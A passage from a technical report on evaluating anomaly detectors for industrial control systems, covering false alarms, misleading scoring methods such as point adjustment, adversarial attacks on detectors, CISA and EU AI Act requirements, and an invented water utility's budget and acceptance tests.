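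An intruder could turn the automatic response against the plant. In the study, the intruder starts in the office network, and three of the agent's six counts measure traffic between that network and the supervisory computers. An intruder who can send traffic that resembles an attack could therefore provoke resets, and interrupt the plant, without breaking into anything further. Le and Stadler didn't test forged traffic, so their results don't show how easily it would fool this agent. The same risk applies to any automatic response, including the fallback controller in the watermarking work, which an intruder might trigger by making good readings look bad. Jia and colleagues' attack, with its 86% share of false flags, would be a nuisance to an operator, but it would trigger unnecessary actions in a system that responds automatically.

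False alarms can cause downtime even without an intruder. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it needlessly resets a process 1% of the time, and each reset stops a pump for five minutes (both figures invented), the pump is down for 2 hours and 24 minutes a day. The study can't establish the true rate, because every test run lasted 50 minutes and had an active attacker. The base-rate problem that ruins a detector's precision would cause downtime here. Pogorelec also notes that the agent's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, so they always assume there is one.

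There is still a good case for some automation. An intruder can do a lot in the hour it takes a crew to reach a pumping station, and resetting a supervisory computer or blocking its connection to the office network needn't interrupt the water supply. A plant could automate actions on computers and connections, limit how many can happen in a shift, and leave every action on the process to a person. It could also use the estimates without the agent, since, as Pogorelec observes, a screen showing how likely it is that an intruder has reached each machine doesn't require reinforcement learning.

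### Manual operation and independent safety systems

The person who decides needs a fallback. The workers in Braham could restore the water because they knew how to run the plant by hand. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose that skill, and that false alarms from AI may cause needless downtime and distract operators into further mistakes. Their guidance ends by stressing human decisions and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

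Manual operation is a dependable fallback only if staff practise it. Running a station by hand for one shift twice a year requires overtime and draws some complaints, but it also reveals faults such as valves that have rusted open and gauges that nobody can read.

Manual operation takes time to start, so a fast hazard also needs an independent safety system. Where possible, that system's own sensor should be wired directly to the pump or valve, because an intruder in the controller could change a limit programmed there. Such a system compares one quantity with one limit, so false data elsewhere doesn't affect it.

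### A small utility's budget

The invented water utility has $20,000 for the first year. The prices here are also invented, and staff time counts towards the budget. The utility's threat statement hasn't changed, so an alarm is useful only if it comes in the first five hours of the draining.

| Option | Cost | Stops this intruder? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the downstream flow meter separately | $1,000 | Probably: the meter showed the drain throughout | Buy |
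| Second level sensor with its own connection | $7,000 | Yes, within 12 minutes | Buy |
| Four written rules, checked in the control room | $2,500 | Only if a rule uses a signal from outside the station | Buy |
| Two manual-operation drills a year | $3,000 | No, but they limit the harm | Buy |
| Authentication gateway at one station | $5,000 | No | Buy one |
| Gateways at all six stations | $30,000 | No | Too expensive |
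| Watermarking | $15,000 | No: the intruder controls the controller, and the pumps only switch on and off | Decline |
| Altered-data training, repeated at each retraining | $12,000 a year | Unknown | Decline |
| Automatic response to alarms | $10,000 | Perhaps, with a new risk of outages | Decline |

The purchases come to $18,500. The remaining $1,500 goes on calibrating the new sensor, because an uncalibrated duplicate would soon be ignored.

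The single gateway goes to the station that reports the downstream flow meter. Two of the utility's new checks depend on that meter, so an intruder who studied them would target its readings next. The gateway makes that harder, at least on the network, but it doesn't stop the intruder in the threat statement.

With the new sensor, the alarm comes 12 minutes after the draining starts. The crew arrives an hour later, when the reservoir has dropped from 5 metres to 4.4. The crew takes the controller off the network and runs the pumps by hand, as it did in the last drill.

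The intruder might start falsifying the level repeatedly to send the crew out for nothing. The utility decides in advance that two unexplained disagreements in a week mean the station has a fault or an intruder, and that someone will run it by hand until they know which. That costs a few nights of overtime. If the pumps stopped automatically at each disagreement, the intruder could choose when the hospital lost pressure.

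## Scoring a detector and judging the result

Whoever approves the invented utility's detector for use will often have an F1 score that a vendor or researcher measured on another plant. The same detector can get very different F1 scores, depending on what the scorer counts, how they chose the threshold and how they divided the data.

### One set of alarms, three scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 readings. Three attacks last 60, 30 and 10 readings, and the other 900 readings are normal. The detector flags 20 scattered readings: one in the 60-reading attack, one in the 30-reading attack and 18 in normal operation.

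| What the scorer counts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.03 |
| Each attack, for recall only | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.17 |
| Each reading, after point adjustment | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 108 (83%) | 0.87 |

This detector flagged 2% of the attack readings and 2% of the normal ones, so it did no better than a program that raises alarms at random.

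The last row uses point adjustment, a common way of scoring detectors on data recorded over time. If the detector flags any reading in an attack, the scorer counts every reading in that attack as flagged. Two correct alarms become 90 while the 18 false ones remain 18, so precision rises from 10% to 83% with no change in the detector's output. The increase comes from counting a hit as a whole attack but a false alarm as a single reading. Crediting a detector for one alarm per attack is still reasonable, since an operator needs only one. For cases where one warning is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, recommends a composite score that combines recall over attacks with precision over readings, as in the middle row.

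Counting attacks also has a weakness, because test data contains few of them. A detector that catches all 14 attacks in BATADAL might still have a true miss rate of 19%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 14 by luck about 5% of the time (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). With SWaT's 36 attacks, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 8%. Both figures assume that future attacks will resemble the recorded ones.

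### How random alarms reach high scores

A detector that flags readings at random, each with probability f, will flag at least one of the n readings in an attack with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

A random detector that flags 1% of readings has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading during a 600-reading attack. The 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset are longer, averaging about 1,500 readings. Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. If the random detector flagged at least one reading in each SWaT attack, point adjustment would therefore give it a recall of 100%, a precision of 93% and an F1 of 0.97.

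Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real benchmarks in 2022. Random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmarks and the lowest ordinary F1, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024).

Researchers have since proposed several replacement scoring rules. One gives credit only if the alarm comes soon after the attack starts, and another only if the detector flags at least a set share of the attack. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested some of these rules on 250 public recordings, each with one signal and one anomaly. Lyu used a detector that produced random output and counted how often it reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table shows how the result changes when a researcher runs the random detector several times and reports only the best run.

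| Score | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point adjustment only if the detector flags half the anomaly | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The replacements work fairly well when researchers run a detector once and report the result. The two weakest fail when researchers report only the best of many runs, which is easy to do with neural networks because their results vary slightly each time they are trained.

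Shi and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). With a single short anomaly, a random detector's AUC varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many tries can be high. Precision varies less, because when anomalies make up 0.3% of the data, random alarms have a precision of about 0.3%, and repeated tries barely improve it. A buyer should therefore ask how many training runs a vendor made, and whether the score is the best or the average. Lyu's recordings are much simpler than data from a plant with 60 signals, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

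### Thresholds and splits that use the answers

Researchers often try many thresholds on the labelled test data and report the highest F1, which Lyu describes as the standard protocol in the field. That F1 measures how well the scores could separate attacks from normal data with an ideal threshold, which a plant can't find because the attacks haven't happened yet. On the 2019 SWaT recording, the F1 of Zizzo and colleagues' retrained detector fell by 0.11 when they chose thresholds without attack data.

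A milder shortcut sets the threshold from the test data without using its labels. *RATFM* (2025), a study of general-purpose time-series models, set it at the mean of the test scores plus three standard deviations. A live detector doesn't have the full recording to average, and the attacks in the recording distort the threshold. For example, if normal scores average 1 and attack scores average 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold based on normal data alone would be 1.6, which separates the two easily. But if 12% of the test readings are attacks, the overall mean rises to 1.24 and the standard deviation to 0.68, so the threshold becomes 3.28 and the detector misses more than nine in ten attack readings. This shortcut can therefore lower a detector's measured performance as well as raise it, and either way the result doesn't describe a detector that a plant could run.

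Random splits cause a different problem because readings one second apart are nearly identical. If a researcher shuffles a recording before dividing it, the water level at 14:03:07 may be in the training data and the level at 14:03:08 in the test data. The detector is then never tested on a period it hasn't seen. Hoque and colleagues found that F1 on power data fell sharply when they split the recordings by time.

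Ozbek and colleagues used both kinds of split in their contamination study. For ten of the eleven detectors, they divided the pooled SWaT readings at random, with 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing. Those detectors trained only on normal readings, but almost every normal test reading had a close neighbour in the training data, which probably kept false alarms low. The researchers also set the threshold using attack readings recorded seconds away from those in the test.

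The LSTM autoencoder kept the readings in their original order, and its test ended with the second half of the attack period. It was also scored on overlapping windows of 30 readings instead of single readings, and a window counts as an attack if any reading in it does. A ten-second attack is therefore ten readings for the other detectors and 39 windows for this one. Because the scores measure different things, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 of 0.881 on clean data and the next detector's 0.876 don't show which detector is better.

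A fairer test uses the data in chronological order. The tester trains the detector on the earliest data, sets the threshold on a later period of normal operation, and scores the detector on the final period, without changing anything after seeing the result.

### Different scores, different winners

Even in a careful test, the best method can depend on the score. Lenz and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wanted one detector that could monitor both network traffic and process data. Their approach needed labels such as "low" and "high" in place of continuous values such as a tank level, so they compared several methods of dividing the values into bins. They used benchmark data with known answers, an advantage no plant has. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, one method had the highest accuracy, another the highest recall,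 and a third did best on scores that also take timing into account.

The method that put equal numbers of readings in each bin shows how far apart the scores can be. All of these come from the same alarms:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 |
| Recall, by reading | 0.00 |
| F1, by reading | 0.00 |
| F1, comparing stretches of alarms with whole attacks | 0.23 |
| The same comparison, with precision weighted far above recall | 0.66 |

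Almost all of the accuracy comes from normal readings that the detector did not flag. A vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 0.77 or 0.66 for a detector that flagged almost none of the attack readings.

An average over a whole data set also hides which attacks a detector catches. *Poster* (2026), a short proof of concept, sorted the attacks in one data set using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored four detectors on each technique. Two detectors read network traffic and two read process data. The best detector varied by technique, and the process-data detectors gave no reliable alerts on one technique that the traffic detectors recognised. A utility that has written a threat statement should look at the scores for the attacks in it before looking at the average.

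Lenz and colleagues also tried a detector based on a large language model, hoping to avoid setting parameters by hand. Monitoring all of SWaT at once needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory on their cluster node. When they gave the model one part of the plant at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly, which made the attacks impossible to pick out. The exception was the fifth stage of the process, where the readings vary little. The experiment was small, and a newer model might do much better. Operators would still need to know why the model raised a particular alert, which the researchers could not determine.

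### Fourteen detectors under attack

Ghosh and colleagues tested fourteen detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. At least half are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and the rest include autoencoders and other models of normal data. In the main test, the attacker can query the detector. When sensors usually move together, the attacker shifts their readings in the same direction so that the result looks plausible.

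Recall fell to zero, or within 0.0001 of it, in ten of the fourteen. The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall but no false-alarm rate, which a reader can calculate. If p is the share of readings that come from attacks, R the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = R·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)

f = 1 − (accuracy − R·p) / (1 − p)

Under attack, the support vector machine flagged every reading, normal or not, so an operator would have had a constant alarm. Its recall of 1 therefore doesn't show that it resisted the attack. Its accuracy and precision were both 0.1214. Attacks make up about 12.1% of SWaT, so R·p is also about 0.121, which makes the fraction in the second formula zero and f equal to 1. Ghosh and colleagues list it as one of two detectors that kept some robustness, perhaps because it had overfitted.

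The same calculation for some of the other detectors gives the following results.

| Detector | Data | Recall before | Recall under attack | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.98 | 0 | 1.4% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.85 | 1.00 | 2.6% | 100% |
| Neural network with smoothed inputs | SWaT | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 37% |
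| One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 0.69 | 0 | 0.3% | 86% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.85 | 0 | 16% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.85 | 0 | 16% | 100% |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.51 | 0 | 30% | nearly 100% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.59 | 0.37 | unclear | 75% |

The neural network with smoothed inputs is the other detector that Ghosh and colleagues call fairly robust. It kept finding attacks, but it also flagged 37% of normal readings, which amounts to almost nine hours of false alarms a day.

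Adversarial training helped little. The naive Bayes classifier had exactly the same scores on unaltered data with and without it, so the training may hardly have changed the model. Under attack, the trained version did worse. The decision tree's recall rose from zero to 0.37, but about 95% of the readings it flagged were normal. The tree's scores before the attack are inconsistent, because its accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of 32% and its precision implies 51%.

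In the main attack tested by Ghosh and colleagues, eight of the fourteen detectors classified fewer than 1% of the readings correctly, so they both missed attacks and flagged normal operation. This seems to contradict the paper's statement that altered data rarely did both at once. The detectors make both kinds of mistake because the search for altered readings counts both. A real intruder would usually want only one, since a burst of false alarms just before an attack might bring a crew to the station. The results therefore describe two separate campaigns, one during attacks and one during normal operation. It is also surprising that small changes could make a random forest misclassify all of the roughly 450,000 readings, so an independent rerun would be useful.

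The other black-box attacks, which used a substitute model, were less successful. They left the random forest's recall at about 0.71 with the study's usual settings. Precision fell from 0.90 to between 0.14 and 0.25, so the attacks mainly caused false alarms. They hid only some of the attack readings, while the attacker who could see the detector's answers hid all of them.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether readings altered to fool one detector would fool another. The success rate was only 0.1214 in one of the four pairs, and they conclude that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently. But 0.1214 is again the share of attack readings in SWaT. The target, a convolutional network, would produce that number if it called every reading normal, because it would get all the normal readings right and all the attacks wrong. The published figures can't confirm that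 it did, but if so, the altered readings hid every attack.

The tests run quickly enough for a small plant to repeat them on a copy of its detector. They took 34 seconds for the decision tree on BATADAL and two and a half days for the support vector machine on SWaT.

### Recordings, simulations and test beds

A detector's starting scores depend on the data set. Before any adversarial attack, the decision tree that Ghosh and colleagues ran on SWaT, which was recorded at a physical test bed, had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.44. A decision tree on BATADAL, which comes from a simulated network, had a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.16. The two data sets also differ in sensors, attacks and logging interval, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from simulation, but a score on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

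| Evidence | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public recording | How detectors compare on the same attacks | The plant's response to false readings, and most seasonal change |
| Running simulation | Attacks that would wreck equipment, and attackers who adapt to the controllers' response | Worn pumps, odd instruments and other untidy details that cause false alarms |
| Physical test bed | Whether an attack works in time on real instruments and networks | Attacks that would damage it, long periods and the scale of a full plant |
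| The plant's own data, with the detector running silently | False alarms and drift | Attacks |

A plant needs at least two of these tests, since no single one covers both its own false alarms and attacks. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) that recommends an order for testing. Under the guidance, operators start on equipment set aside for testing, where rough imitations let them repeat tests quickly, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware but don't run the plant. They bring the AI into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. Virtual controllers can speed this up when a test doesn't need to reproduce physical effects.

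The production stage can be fairly safe for an anomaly detector. The detector can receive live data for a few months while its alarms go to a log instead of the operators. This measures false alarms under real conditions.

### What official documents ask for

CISA's guidance also says operators should know how often the system will raise false alarms and miss real events, and should compare the false alarms with the base rate of true ones. That comparison brought precision below 1% for a plant under attack for one hour a year. The guidance recommends regular tests by people acting as attackers, and threat models that include adversarial inputs and data poisoning. It also says vendors should disclose what AI their products contain, and operators should be able to switch it off. The guidance is voluntary and sets no limit on false alarms. It warns that international technical standards for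 AI are mostly written for office computing, so a plant can't simply adopt one.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it places its heaviest duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. These must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act also requires measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, though the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces adds "where appropriate". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but this requirement doesn't specify which metrics to use, so a buyer still has to check whether a declared F1 is point-adjusted.

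An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from McCann FitzGerald, adds that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A plant that retrains its detector every month should ask its lawyers what counts as a significant change.

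A detector used only for cybersecurity does not count as high-risk under the critical infrastructure heading of the EU AI Act, according to draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald explains that the heading covers a system only if it is a safety component, it is used to run a listed service such as water or electricity supply, and the operator is a designated critical entity. The draft distinguishes safety components, which directly protect the physical plant, from cybersecurity components. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be legally binding even in final form, although regulators will probably follow them.

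The line is hard to draw for a detector that reads process data. European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from electricity grids that point in different directions:

- A system that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdowns, is high-risk.
- A system that finds anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them is not.
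- A system that watches network traffic for intruders, alerts security staff and works independently of the control systems is not.

The invented utility's detector resembles the last of these in purpose and the first in the data it reads. If the duty engineer starts using its alarms to decide when to stop a pump, the case for calling it a safety component grows stronger. SRD Rechtsanwälte reports that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The documented purpose matters a great deal, so the utility should write down what the detector is for and review that statement when people start using the detector differently.

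### An acceptance report

Neither document sets a number, so the plant has to set its own before it sees any results. One number to ask for is false alarms per day, which would be about 29 for the random detector with an F1 of 0.87, at one reading a minute.

The report for the invented utility opens with its threat statement, the detector version, the data used to set the threshold and the number of training runs. Five lines of results follow, also invented.

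| Measure | How the utility measures it | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | Separate alarms over 90 days with no known attack | 0.4 on average, 5 on the worst day | 1 on average |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the drain to the alarm | 12 minutes; 72 minutes without the second level sensor | 5 hours |
| Largest hidden deviation | How far the true level can fall below the reported one in a day with no alarm | 0.1 metres; 1.2 metres without the second sensor | 0.5 metres |
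| Sensors an attacker needs | Smallest set of signals that hides the whole drain | 11, on three separate routes | More than one route |
| Behaviour after retraining | The same tests on the next three monthly models | Delay without the second sensor rises to 95 minutes; nothing else changes | 2 hours |

The false-alarm line counts each alarm once, however many readings it covers, because the duty engineer responds to it once. There were 36 alarms in the 90 days, a count that could easily have been six higher or lower by chance. A one-week trial would have produced about three, far too few to tell a good detector from a mediocre one. The worst day was when the fire brigade tested its hydrants, so the utility asks the brigade to call before the next test.

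The detection delay and the hidden deviation need separate lines in a report because the delay alone misses attacks slow enough to avoid detection. Without the second sensor, the flow meter reveals a drain at full speed after 72 minutes, when the reservoir has dropped 0.6 metres. An intruder who drains only 5 centimetres an hour never triggers that check and lowers the reservoir by 1.2 metres in a day.

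For the fourth line, the tester starts with the nine signals from the north station and adds others until the drain stays hidden. The attacker also needs the second level sensor and the downstream flow meter, which send their readings by two other routes. The report lists all three routes and who maintains them, because a contractor with access to all three would be much better able to hide the drain than the intruder in the threat statement.

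The detector passes every line except the one for hidden deviation when the second sensor is out of service. At 5 centimetres an hour, the level would be off by half a metre after ten hours. The utility therefore approves the detector on condition that, whenever that sensor fails, someone measures the reservoir with a tape at least every ten hours until the sensor works again. The approval lasts a year, but ends sooner if the utility replaces the flow meter, moves the sensor to another network or changes how it sets the threshold.
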